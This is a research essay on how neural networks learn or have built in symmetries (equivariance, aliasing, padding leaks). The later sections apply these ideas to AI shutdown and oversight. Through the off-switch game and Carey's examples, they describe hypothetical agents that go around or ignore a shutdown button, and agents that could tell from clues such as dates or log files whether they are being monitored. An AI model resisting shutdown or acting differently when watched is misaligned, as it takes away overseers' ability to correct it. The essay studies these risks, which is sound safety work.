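In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) measure how much an imperfectly learned symmetry matters for the task, which neither of these experiments shows. They split a network's loss into two parts by rotating a molecule, running the network on it, and rotating the output back. If the network is exactly equivariant, the result is the same for every rotation. Otherwise the results vary, but their average over all rotations is exactly equivariant. With squared error, the total loss is the error of this average prediction plus the equivariance error, which is the spread of the individual predictions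 around the average.

Suppose the right answer is 10, and a network predicts 11 in one orientation and 13 in another. The squared errors are 1 and 9, so the loss, their mean, is 5. The average prediction is 12, which has a squared error of 4. Each prediction is 1 away from that average, so the equivariance error is 1, or one fifth of the loss.

The researchers applied this split to three kinds of network, none of them exactly equivariant by design:

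- **Force prediction:** a network with 6 million weights predicted the force on each atom in a small molecule, after training on 950,000 examples.
- **Flow matching:** networks with 60 million and 400 million weights learned to turn random noise into the backbone of a protein, using 225,000 known structures.
- **Denoising:** a network with 111 million weights cleaned up noisy three-dimensional images of drug-like molecules, using 1.1 million examples and only quarter-turns.

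In all three tasks, equivariance error fell to 2% or less of the loss on unseen data within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. In denoising, the error started at about 80%. The drop took a similar number of steps regardless of the size of the training set. For flow matching, it happened 4% of the way through the first pass over the full data, and around the 53rd pass when the training set had about 200 proteins.

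Shen and colleagues attribute this speed to the shape of the loss. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, because steps small enough for the steep directions make little progress in the flat ones. The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Early in training, the condition number for equivariance error was about 1,000 times smaller than for the rest of the loss in force prediction, 100 times smaller in flow matching and 10 times smaller in denoising. They calculated the condition numbers for small subsets of each network's weights.

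Some equivariance error remained after the drop. In force prediction, it fell to about 0.1% of the loss. The paper gives figures between 0.006% and 0.3% for later in training, so the final value is small but uncertain. In flow matching, the percentage depended on how far the network had got in turning noise into a protein. After a million training steps, it was 0.04% for pure noise, peaked at about 6% nine tenths of the way to the finished structure, and was 3% when the structure was nearly finished. In denoising, it was between 5% and 10% after 50,000 training steps.

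Equivariance error's share of the loss can rise without the network becoming less symmetric. In force prediction, the share rose from 0.1% to 0.3% in the standard run because equivariance error had levelled off while the rest of the loss kept falling. With very small training sets of 500 or 5,000 molecules, however, the error itself kept growing after its initial drop.

The departures from symmetry are also larger than these percentages suggest, because the loss squares every error. If equivariance error is 2% of the loss, the typical departure from symmetry is about 14% as large as the typical prediction error, since 0.14² is about 0.02. If equivariance error is 6% of the loss, the departure is about 24% as large, and if it is 0.1%, the departure is about 3% as large.

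The force-prediction network contains something close to the weight b in the two-weight model. Everything before its final layer is exactly invariant by design. The final layer has separate weights for the x, y and z components of the force, and the whole network is exactly equivariant if the three sets are identical. Shen and colleagues proved that equivariance error grows roughly with the square of the differences between the sets. Training brought the sets close together but did not make them equal. The designers could have made them equal by using one set for all three directions. This network had less to learn than the others, which may explain its smaller residue.

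More data can help even without deliberate augmentation. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) reports experiments on networks that add fine detail to coarse pictures of a turbulent flow. Equivariance error fell as the number of training samples grew, whether or not the researchers added rotated copies. Turbulence contains similar swirls in many orientations, so the data already includes some rotated examples. The effect was stronger in the middle of the channel than near the wall, where the flow has a more definite direction.

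For most scientific uses, a small remaining symmetry error does not justify an exactly equivariant design. Shen and colleagues note that exactly equivariant networks can run 10 to 100 times slower, so an ordinary network may reach a lower total loss in the same computing time. Averaging the ordinary network's outputs over rotations can remove the symmetry error afterwards.

### When augmentation gives exact symmetry

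In theory, training on augmented data can produce exact symmetry under certain conditions. In the two-weight model, b stays at exactly zero if it starts there and every batch contains complete mirrored pairs. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2025) describes a similar result for a wide range of networks. If the weights start out exactly symmetric, they stay symmetric under idealised training, which includes every transformation and moves the weights continuously down the slope of the loss instead of in separate steps.

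Training that starts from an asymmetric network may never reach a symmetric solution. In a model with a single unwanted weight b, augmentation can make the loss the same at b and −b, so its slope at b = 0 must be zero. That point could be a minimum or a maximum. If it is a maximum, training amplifies even the slightest departure from symmetry. The two-weight model avoids this problem because its loss has a minimum at zero.

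Nordenfors and Flinth proved that a strong enough penalty on the asymmetric part of the weights makes training move toward symmetry where it would otherwise move away. The asymmetric part then shrinks exponentially, like b in the two-weight model. It becomes as small as the designers want but does not reach zero in a finite time. The required strength of the penalty depends on how far from symmetry the training starts.

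The researchers tested this on small image networks. They started from symmetric weights, added random noise and trained the networks on digits. With a penalty coefficient of 1, networks trained on randomly rotated digits stayed close to symmetry, while those trained on upright digits drifted away. With a coefficient of 0.0001, both groups drifted away.

Unlike the penalty that Moskalev and colleagues used, this one acts on the weights and does not penalise symmetric networks, however sensitive they are. But designers can apply it only if they know which weights are symmetric, and with that knowledge they could build the symmetry in directly.

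Averaging the predictions of many networks can also produce exact symmetry. Suppose half of a large collection of two-weight models start at b = 1 and half at b = −1. After any number of noise-free training steps, each model with a positive b has a counterpart with a negative b of the same size, so the average prediction is exactly symmetric. Huang and colleagues restate a general version for full-sized networks. If the starting weights come from a symmetric distribution, the average over infinitely many independently trained networks is exactly equivariant at every point in training. They add that engineers can infer little from the result about any single network.

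Averaging over a finite collection of models leaves some error. If each model's b varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 100 models is typically about 0.01 away from zero, and reducing this to 0.001 takes 10,000 models. The guarantee also covers only the transformations used in training. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) bounds the error when an infinite collection trained on a limited set of rotations is applied to others. The bound depends on how much each new rotation differs from the nearest one in the training set.

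A Bayesian neural network gets a similar average from one training run. It stores a probability distribution over its weights, and for each prediction it averages the outputs of several sets of weights drawn from that distribution. Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026) proved in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* that training on fully augmented data can keep a symmetric distribution symmetric. The average over all possible draws is then exactly equivariant. A computer can make only a limited number of draws, and the bound on the extra error shrinks with the square root of that number.

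In tests on pictures of clothing in four orientations, about 93% of an ordinary augmented network's predictions matched its most common answer for the same picture. The best of three methods for making the weight distribution symmetric raised this to about 97%. The guarantee also depends on the training algorithm. Plain gradient descent preserves the symmetric distribution, but the popular AdamW does not, because it rescales the step for each weight separately.

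In these results, exact symmetry comes from something the designers arrange, such as a symmetric starting point or an average over infinitely many networks. A single network trained from random weights has neither.

### From learned symmetry to learned safety

If a network only approximates a symmetry as simple as a quarter-turn, training may seem unlikely to make an agent exactly indifferent to shutdown. This is an argument by analogy, because none of these experiments involved an agent with a shutdown button.

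The small leftover error is the part of the analogy that carries over best. The shrinking steps and random batches that keep b away from zero would also leave an error in shutdown compensation that a network learned by minimising a squared error. Whether that error would matter depends on the tolerance range. In the earlier payment example, an error of 0.003 is harmless if the agent loses 0.1 by manipulating, but can be too large if it loses only 0.001.

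The symmetry experiments do not establish a lower limit on this error. Most of the researchers were studying ordinary training, where an error of 0.1% or even 2% hardly affects the result. Engineers who needed a smaller error could use larger batches, smaller steps or a stronger penalty. The experiments are therefore evidence that training leaves some error, but not that the error must be too large to be safe.

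The digit experiment also suggests caution about behavioural tests. The augmented network was nearly as accurate as the one with built-in invariance, yet its invariance failed soon after the images changed. An agent might leave its shutdown button alone in every training scenario because it has learned a separate response to each. Its good record would then be weak evidence of how it would behave in a new one. But the digit classifier was a small network with 10,000 training images, and results from Kvinge and colleagues suggest that other networks keep more of their invariance on new data.

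Symmetry is in one respect an easier target than shutdown compensation, because engineers know the transformation. They can use it to turn one labelled photograph into four correct examples, and they can check whether a network's answers agree without knowing the right answer. They cannot do the same for shutdown compensation, because the correct amount varies from task to task and the agent's behaviour does not reveal it.

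One part of the shutdown problem can still be written as an invariance. Under the correction formula of Soares and colleagues, the agent's ranking of its possible first actions does not depend on how likely the programmers are to press the shutdown button. Designers could change the probability of a press in a training scenario and penalise the agent if its first action changes, without knowing how large the correction should be.

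For this to work, the designers must be able to change the probability of a press and nothing else. That is easy if a scenario states the probability as a number. In ordinary use, though, an agent might infer it from the tone of an email or from its own recent mistakes, and nobody can list all such clues in advance. Similar problems arise with images. Kvinge and colleagues point out that their measures do not apply to a change of background, because no known group of transformations describes it. Moskalev and colleagues note that their penalty also requires a known set of transformations.

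Unlike an image classifier, an agent also has some control over the situations it faces. Suppose an agent estimates the value of 1,000 possible actions, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.003. The largest error will typically be about 0.01. If the actions are otherwise almost equally good, an agent that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick an action whose value it overestimates by a large amount. A molecular network's average equivariance error is a good guide to its performance on typical molecules, but a similar average for this agent would understate the errors that influence its choices.

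## How a symmetry is built in, and where it leaks

Designers who know the transformation can build the symmetry into the network instead of relying on training to produce it. They can tie weights together, average the network's output over all the transformations, or move every input to a standard position first. Each method gives exact symmetry whatever weights training produces, provided that every part of the network preserves the symmetry, but many real networks contain a part that doesn't.

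### Tying weights

Weight tying forces several connections in a network to share one weight. Suppose a layer turns two numbers, x₁ and x₂, into two outputs, and swapping the inputs should swap the outputs. An unrestricted layer has four weights. The designers allow only two, a and b:

first output = a·x₁ + b·x₂

second output = b·x₁ + a·x₂

Swapping x₁ and x₂ changes the first output to a·x₂ + b·x₁, which was the second output before. This holds for any a and b. Training can change both weights, but there is no separate weight that would let it treat x₁ and x₂ differently.

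*Autoequivariant Network Search via Group Decomposition* (2021) gives a general method. Designers find the sets of entries in a table of weights that the transformations would move onto one another, and give every entry in a set the same value.

Cohen and Welling's networks build in symmetry under quarter-turns. A layer applies one filter in four orientations, producing four response maps. When the image turns by 90 degrees, each map also turns and moves to the next place in the list of four. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) prove this in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* by relabelling the pixels in the sum that defines each response. If the last step averages over all four maps and all positions, the output is invariant, because an average does not depend on the order of its terms.

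### Averaging over the transformations

The second method leaves the network alone and averages its outputs. Suppose training has left a small unwanted term in the earlier two-weight model, so that it computes f(x) = x² + 0.01x instead of x². The average of its outputs for x and −x is

½ [(x² + 0.01x) + (x² − 0.01x)] = x²

The unwanted term vanishes completely, and it would vanish just the same if its weight were 5 instead of 0.01.

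For a set of N transformations, the averaged network is

F(x) = (1/N) Σ g⁻¹ f(gx)

The formula transforms the input by g, runs the network, undoes g on the output, and averages over every g in the set. To see that F is equivariant, apply some h from the set to the input first. The sum then contains the terms g⁻¹ f(ghx). Let k = gh, so g⁻¹ = h k⁻¹. As g runs through the set, k runs through the same set in a different order, so F(hx) = h F(x). The proof requires that combining or undoing members of the set always gives another member. An average over 0 and 90 degrees alone would fail, because turning the image by 90 degrees changes those two orientations into 90 and 180.

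The proof holds for any f, so designers can put this wrapper around a network that someone else has already trained. The answer can still be wrong. For example, if the network had computed x³, the average would be zero for every input.

The method runs the network N times for each answer, so it cannot cover all rotations in three dimensions, of which there are infinitely many. Shen and colleagues found that five to ten random rotations gave a stable estimate of the average in their molecular tasks, which is good enough for measuring errors but not exact. Designers also cannot choose a very fine finite set. Lippmann and Hamprecht point out that, apart from groups that are essentially planar, the only finite sets of 3D rotations that are complete in this sense are the symmetries of the Platonic solids, and the largest of those has 60 rotations. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant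 Network Design* (2021) reduces the number of runs by averaging over a small set of transformations computed from each input. The average is still exactly equivariant if that set turns with the input.

### Moving inputs to a standard position

The third method, canonicalization, needs only one run. In the sign-flip example, the standard position of x is |x|, so the same network computes x² + 0.01|x|. This output is exactly symmetric but still contains the unwanted term, because canonicalization only makes asymmetric errors the same for x and −x, whereas averaging cancels them.

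Code or a small network computes a set of axes from the positions of a molecule's atoms. The system rotates the molecule to align it with those axes, runs the main network, and rotates the result back. If R is the rotation that aligns the original molecule, then turning the molecule by Q first changes the aligning rotation to RQᵀ, where Qᵀ undoes Q. An atom originally at x ends up at (RQᵀ)(Qx) = Rx, exactly where it would have been without the turn.

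This works only if the input determines its own axes. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe an almost perfect sphere with one tiny dent, which fixes the direction of an axis. Smoothing out the dent and making another elsewhere hardly changes the shape, but the axis may then point in a very different direction. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) proves that no rule for choosing the axes can avoid such jumps for rotations and reflections of a set of points when there are more points than dimensions.

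The smallest case is two points on a line, at x₁ and x₂, with a transformation that flips both signs. The standard position of (x₁, x₂) must be either the pair itself or (−x₁, −x₂). Suppose the pair moves gradually along a semicircle from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). A rule without jumps can't switch between keeping the pair and flipping it along the way, so it must keep both ends or flip both. But (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are mirror images and need the same standard position, so the rule has to keep one and flip the other, which it can't do without a jump.

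The symmetry stays exact despite the jumps, but two nearly identical inputs can get very different outputs. Lippmann and Hamprecht report that such axes usually withstand random disturbances, and that averaging over several candidate axes can help. An agent that chooses its own situations may meet the jumps more often than it would by chance.

### Why every layer has to comply

A deep network is a chain of layers, and designers usually prove its symmetry one layer at a time. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are both equivariant. Then

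f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(g f₁(x)) = g f₂(f₁(x))

The first step uses the equivariance of f₁, and the second uses that of f₂. The same argument applies to each added layer, so a chain of any length is equivariant. The form of g can differ between layers. For example, a quarter-turn of the image can become a quarter-turn of each of four maps and a shift along the list. However, the form of g on one layer's output must match its form on the next layer's input.

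The proof fails if any layer does not meet the condition. Lippmann and Hamprecht give an example with ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves an arrow with coordinates (1, 1) unchanged, and a half-turn then takes it to (−1, −1). If the half-turn comes first, ReLU receives (−1, −1) and changes it to (0, 0). Networks that handle arrows therefore often use a gate, which multiplies the whole arrow by one number that does not depend on orientation. ReLU does meet the condition in Cohen and Welling's design, because a quarter-turn there only moves the numbers to new places.

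Computers also round their results, so even an exact design leaves a tiny error in the symmetry. In *Implicit Equivariance in Convolutional Networks* (2021), a network with quarter-turn symmetry built in had layer errors between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁸ on handwritten digits, compared with 0.1 to 1 for a network trained on rotated copies. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports a symmetry error of about 10⁻⁶ in a trained network that predicts how a scene will change. The network's prediction error was the same at every orientation. For an ordinary network trained without augmentation, the prediction error was 13.8 times larger at unfamiliar orientations than at familiar ones in two dimensions, and 17.2 times larger in three. Rounding errors of this size matter only when the tolerance is almost zero.

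### What exact symmetry costs

Shen and colleagues attribute part of the 10- to 100-fold slowdown of some 3D designs to unoptimised code. Several direct measurements are near or below the bottom of that range. *Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images* (2022) found a slowdown of about ten times, as did *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (2024), which compared an equivariant transformer with an ordinary one of the same size. In *Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers* (2025), equivariant networks took about 3.5 to 5 times as long to train. For flat images, *GMR-Conv* (2025) reports extra computation of four and eight times for two common designs.

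In 3D, much of the computation goes into combining features that describe directions and more complicated shapes. The network has to combine them by a fixed rule that preserves their behaviour under rotation. If L is the finest level of angular detail, the simplest method takes a number of operations proportional to L⁶, so doubling the detail multiplies the work by 64. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe an equivalent method that needs only L³, which reduces the factor to 8. Better code also helps, and *E3J* (2026) reports that its version of these operations uses over 80% of the available memory bandwidth. *Platonic Transformers* (2025) uses only the rotations of a Platonic solid, in a network that needs no more computation than an ordinary transformer, but the symmetry under all other rotations is then only approximate.

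A slower network can still be the better choice. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained two kinds of transformer to predict how solid objects move and collide. The equivariant one needed about 61 operations per weight for each piece of input, compared with 6 for the ordinary one, but it had the lower error at every total amount of computation they tried, over a thousandfold range. They counted theoretical operations, and they warn that two networks with the same count could differ by as much as tenfold in actual training time. *Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers* (2026) found that, on data from particle collisions, the ordinary transformer was best when an answer had to come within about a millisecond, and the equivariant ones were best when more time was available.

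Researchers disagree about whether the advantage lasts as networks grow. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) concludes that built-in symmetry matters even more at larger scales, at least for predicting forces between atoms. But the developers of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, found that they did not need built-in rotational symmetry and left it out to simplify the architecture. Lippmann and Hamprecht call the evidence conflicting. These comparisons all concern accuracy. A designer who needs exact symmetry may have to accept a less accurate network to get it.

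Some symmetries take almost no work to build in. A transformer receives the order of its inputs through added position codes. If designers leave these codes out, reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs. Brehmer and colleagues left them out of both their networks because the pieces of a scene have no natural order.

### Aliasing

Convolutional networks ought to be equivariant to shifts, but most also reduce the image's resolution between layers. This can cause aliasing, in which fine detail turns into false coarse detail.

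Suppose the brightness along a row of an image follows a wave that repeats seven times across the row, and a layer keeps only eight evenly spaced samples, numbered k = 0 to 7. The samples are cos(2π · 7k/8). Since 7k/8 = k − k/8 and whole turns make no difference, the samples equal cos(2πk/8), a wave that repeats only once. Eight samples can represent at most four repeats, so the faster wave shows up as a slower one.

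When the image shifts right by half the distance between samples, the result depends on whether the shift or the sampling comes first. If the image shifts first, the result is cos(2πk/8 + 7π/8). If the layer samples first and the slow wave then shifts by the same distance, the result is cos(2πk/8 − π/8). These are half a cycle apart, so each is the negative of the other. A shift by one whole sample gives the same result in either order, so tests that move an image by whole pixels can miss the problem.

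ReLU and similar functions cause aliasing even when the resolution stays the same, because they add higher frequencies to the signal. Squaring is a simple example. The square of a wave that repeats three times contains a wave that repeats six times, which looks the same on eight samples as one that repeats twice.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how much such errors matter in practice. For a rotation g by a small angle t, the Lie derivative is the limit of

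[g⁻¹ f(gx) − f(x)] / t

as t shrinks to zero. It is the rate at which the output starts to go wrong as the input starts to turn. If a classifier's score rises from 2.000 to 2.003 when the image turns by a hundredth of a degree, the rate is about 0.3 per degree. The researchers square these rates and average them over outputs and images. A rate of zero for every possible input would mean exact symmetry, because a large rotation consists of many tiny ones. An average over test images is weaker evidence.

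The measure also shows how much error each layer adds. Later layers then magnify or shrink that error. In the convolutional networks, much of the error came from reducing resolution and from functions like ReLU. In the vision transformers, the largest source was cutting the picture into patches before processing it. *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-aliasing* (2025) found that errors grew as they passed deeper into its networks.

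Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to 410 image classifiers. More accurate models tended to be more equivariant. Among models of equal accuracy, they found no significant difference in equivariance between convolutional networks and transformers, although only convolutional networks are designed with shift symmetry. Larger models, more data and better training methods reduced equivariance error more than adding an anti-aliasing filter did.

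All the models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on unfamiliar images such as medical pictures of tissue and retinas. Equivariance fell by about the same amount in convolutional networks and transformers. The main advantage of a built-in symmetry should be that it holds on unfamiliar data, but the leaks seem to have removed that advantage. This result is not evidence against exact designs. On digits rotated by any angle, a fine-tuned transformer had an error rate of 1.14%, which beat several strict designs, but the best strict design had an error rate of 0.68%.

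Engineers can reduce aliasing by blurring away the finest detail before they lower the resolution. In one test in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026), lowering the resolution without blurring raised equivariance error by 62%, from 0.134 to 0.217, while blurring first brought it down to 0.153. The starting error was above zero because the test used a rotation angle that a square grid of pixels cannot represent exactly. Reducing aliasing thoroughly means changing most of the network. *UNet-AF* (2026) replaces or filters the layers that raise or lower resolution, the ReLU functions and the normalisation layers, which rescale the signal.

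Training may weaken a partial repair. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an image network with anti-aliasing layers that made it much more equivariant to shifts before training began, but the improvement faded as training went on. The researchers suspect that some aliasing remained at the image borders and in the nonlinear functions, and that training amplified it because it happened to help with the task. They kept the layers and added a penalty for equivariance error to the loss.

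### Networks that recover what the design hides

*Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, 2023) shows that a single pixel of image width can determine whether a symmetry holds. Suppose a layer divides a picture of 5 × 5 pixels into blocks of 2 × 2, starting at the top left, and keeps the largest number in each. The blocks don't cover the last row or column. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees moves a different edge into the uncovered part, so the layer produces different numbers. For a picture i pixels wide, a filter k pixels wide and steps of s pixels, quarter-turn symmetry is exact if i − k is a multiple of s. In the example, 5 − 2 is 3, which is not a multiple of 2.

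Edixhoven then built a small network whose design should have kept its output the same when an image was given a quarter-turn, and trained it to tell an image from its rotated copy. The network's filter was 3 pixels wide and moved in steps of 2. The network told the two apart perfectly when the images were 32 pixels wide, but couldn't tell them apart at all when they were 33 pixels wide.

That network's task required it to break the symmetry. Edixhoven also trained larger networks on ordinary tasks, with image sizes that left the same gap. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, equivariance error in the last stage rose sharply partway through training. Photographs have a usual way up, so orientation could be useful there. But the error also grew on microscope images of tissue, where orientation means nothing, and this time test accuracy did not seem to rise with it. Training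 can apparently increase the error even without a visible benefit.

The leak can also improve a network's test scores. On upright digits, the exact network scored 97.7% and the two leaky ones 98.4% and 98.5%, perhaps because exact symmetry makes it harder to tell a 6 from a 9. Designers who choose by accuracy on familiar data would therefore pick a leaky network, even though the exact one did clearly better on digits in orientations absent from training.

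Image borders reveal position in a similar way. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, put the same small picture in either the top left or the bottom right corner of a black image. Their network had one filter, followed by ReLU and a step that kept only the largest response anywhere in the image. That step should discard all position information, but the network identified the corner perfectly.

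A row of five pixels shows how this is possible. Let the filter output at each pixel be the brightness of its right-hand neighbour, with zero beyond the edge. If only the fifth pixel is bright, the output at the fourth is 1, so the largest response is 1. If only the first pixel is bright, the largest response is 0, because the first pixel is not the right-hand neighbour of any other. The largest response therefore depends on which end the bright pixel is at, even though it is supposed to carry no information about position.

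The effect reaches far from the edge when a network has many layers. Kayhan and van Gemert surrounded their images with increasingly wide black borders, and a medium-sized network called ResNet-18 could still learn to tell the corners apart even with a border of 128 pixels. The effect can therefore reach every pixel of a standard 224-pixel image, where none is more than 112 pixels from an edge. Networks with random weights could tell the corners apart only near the edge, so training had extended the effect. One remedy is to compute extra outputs beyond the edge, so that every part of the filter passes over every pixel. In the five-pixel row, an extra output to the left of the first pixel would include that pixel and restore the missing 1.

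*Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) traces the effect to the zeros added around an image, and reports that networks without them do not encode position. In an earlier experiment, reported in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020), removing the zeros from one network greatly reduced the position information in it. Kayhan and van Gemert's analysis suggests instead that removing the zeros would strengthen the effect, since a filter would miss even more of the pixels near the edge. The two analyses may describe different leaks. The zeros mark the edge and can give the network information about position all over the image, while missed pixels matter mainly for objects close to the border.

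Averaging over all positions does not reliably remove position information either. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found that it survives in the pattern of averages across channels. If one filter responds mostly to objects on the left and another mostly to objects on the right, their averages together show where the object was.

### Which safety properties are symmetries

To build in a safety property by these methods, designers must state it as "when the input changes in this way, the output stays the same or changes in a known way". They also need code that can apply the change to any input.

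Indifference to the order of options passes this test. Suppose an agent scores a list of possible plans and tends to favour whichever comes first. Code can reorder a list, so all three constructions are available:

| Method | Network runs for 5 options | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average each option's score over every order | 120 | 10 options need 3,628,800 runs |
| Sort the options alphabetically first | 1 | The bias now favours options early in the alphabet |
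| Score each option alone with the same weights | 5 | The network cannot compare options |

The code that makes the final choice must respect the symmetry, just as every layer must. If two options have equal scores and the code picks the one listed first, the result again depends on their order. Breaking ties by the content of the options avoids this.

Designers may want an agent to behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but this symmetry fails the test because, as with the probability of a press, nobody can list every clue that might reveal an observer. Code can switch a single "monitoring: on" field, and averaging over that field makes the agent exactly invariant to it. But code cannot remove every other sign of an observer, such as an unusually tidy task, a new log file or the wording of a request, and the averaging does not guarantee invariance to those.

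A seemingly simpler solution is to withhold the information. If a network never receives a number, its output cannot depend directly on that number, and this holds exactly for any weights. But the guarantee covers only changes to the number while all other inputs stay fixed. If designers remove the monitoring field but monitoring takes place only on weekdays, an agent that can see the date still has the information. Even an input that matched the missing field only 90% of the time would let a network guess the field correctly that often. The other source can also be indirect. In the image experiments, nobody supplied position as an input, but the networks recovered it from the edges.

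Withholding the probability of a press from the shutdown agent would be very useful if it worked. In the earlier example, the default action was worth 10 if no press followed, and preventing or causing the press was worth 9.9. Suppose fixed code calculates expected utility and uses the same probability q for every action, whatever the real one is. An action a is then worth

(1 − q) · v(a) + q · c

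The payment c adds the same amount to all three actions, so the agent prefers the default for any c, as long as q is less than 1, and the compensation no longer has to be exact.

This works only if the learned component supplies nothing but v(a), the value of an action when no press follows. If a network instead learns the total value of each action from experience, hiding the probability of a press achieves little, because an action description such as "disconnect the button" already indicates that a press is unlikely to follow.

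## Hard-coded shutdown when the agent can avoid the button

Designers might not need an override if the agent had its own reasons to let people switch it off. In one well-known model, uncertainty about what people want could give the agent those reasons.

### Deference without dedicated code

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for one person without knowing exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It can bypass the off switch and act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

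A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0 every time, while a robot that decides alone gets the larger of 0 and the average of U. Waiting is never worse, and it is better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Neth (2025) illustrates this in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

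Asking helps because Alice's answer depends on what the booking is worth to her. If the off switch were triggered at random, waiting would gain the robot nothing. A robot that already knows U also gains nothing by waiting, and it has a reason to act alone if the person might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. They add that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

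Neth shows how little human error it can take to remove the incentive. Suppose Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or she is not honest about what she wants. Asking is then worth

0.9(1 − ε) · 45 + 0.1ε · (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

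This drops below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. With the original range of −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and beats booking until ε reaches about 31%. An agent can therefore still have reason to defer to a human who sometimes makes mistakes, but a more confident agent stops deferring at a lower error rate.

Neth accepts that it may be right for a confident agent to overrule a doubtful answer if the agent's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard.

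Neth also doubts that real agents will always want to learn. The argument for waiting resembles a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off on average. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, so a real agent can at best approximate it. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may also prefer not to learn. Neth does not estimate how often such agents would refuse to defer, but argues that even one refusal could do irreversible harm.

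Deference can fail even if the person is perfectly rational and the agent hears every answer correctly. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine a user who wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

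| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving only on the new system, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, but half the time the user has no chance to stop the assistant. The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, although Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can make an assistant defer less.

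### When the agent's reward function is wrong

In these examples the agent has the right objective and is only missing some facts. Carey objects that people most need an off switch when the agent has the wrong objective, a case that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left to future work.

Carey makes the point with a series of small games. An agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The agent does not know θ but can learn about it from the person's orders. With probability 0.1, a programming error reverses a sign, so the agent believes the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ. The agent does not know that this error is possible.

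A faulty agent therefore expects either 2 or 54 from the risky option. Both are better than 1, so no order can change its choice. The agent is uncertain about the person's preferences, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends, but its uncertainty does not include the possibility of this error.

In 5% of cases, the agent is faulty and θ is 1. The loss of 50 in those cases lowers the person's expected value by 2.5. Even if every other case gave the maximum of 2, the total would be −0.6, so no strategy gives the person a positive expected value.

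Carey next lets the person order a shutdown, worth 0, before the agent reaches the risky option, but the agent decides whether to obey. A faulty agent expects continuing to be worth 2 or 54, so it carries on and the expected loss remains.

The result changes when Carey hard-codes the agent to obey the shutdown order. The person first orders the safe option. A sound agent takes it and earns 1. A faulty agent heads for the risky option, which reveals the fault, and the person shuts it down, which yields 0. The expected value of this strategy is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, even though the override does not correct the agent's reward function.

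The loss returns if the agent can reach the risky option without passing the button. A faulty agent predicts that a rational person would never shut it down, but it assigns a chance of under 1% to the person choosing at random. Going around the button carries no penalty, so even that small chance is enough to make the agent do it.

Designers might try to draw the agent back to the button by paying it to shut down. The published version of Carey's paper gives the exact payments:

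| Agent's reward for shutting down | Agent's reward for the detour itself | What a faulty agent does | Person's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Takes the detour | Negative |
| 100 | 0 | Shuts down | 0 |
| What it expects from carrying on | −0.01 | Goes to the button | 0.9 |
| What it expects from carrying on | 0.01 | Takes the detour | Negative |

A reward of 100 is more than either version of the agent could earn by working, so sound agents shut down too and the person gets nothing useful. In the last two rows, the designers set the compensation to what the agent expects to earn once it reaches the button. The agent then goes to the button if avoiding it would reduce its reward by 0.01, but not if avoiding it would add 0.01. Carey considers a small gain just as realistic as a small loss, because the agent might find another use for the button's hardware or computing resources.

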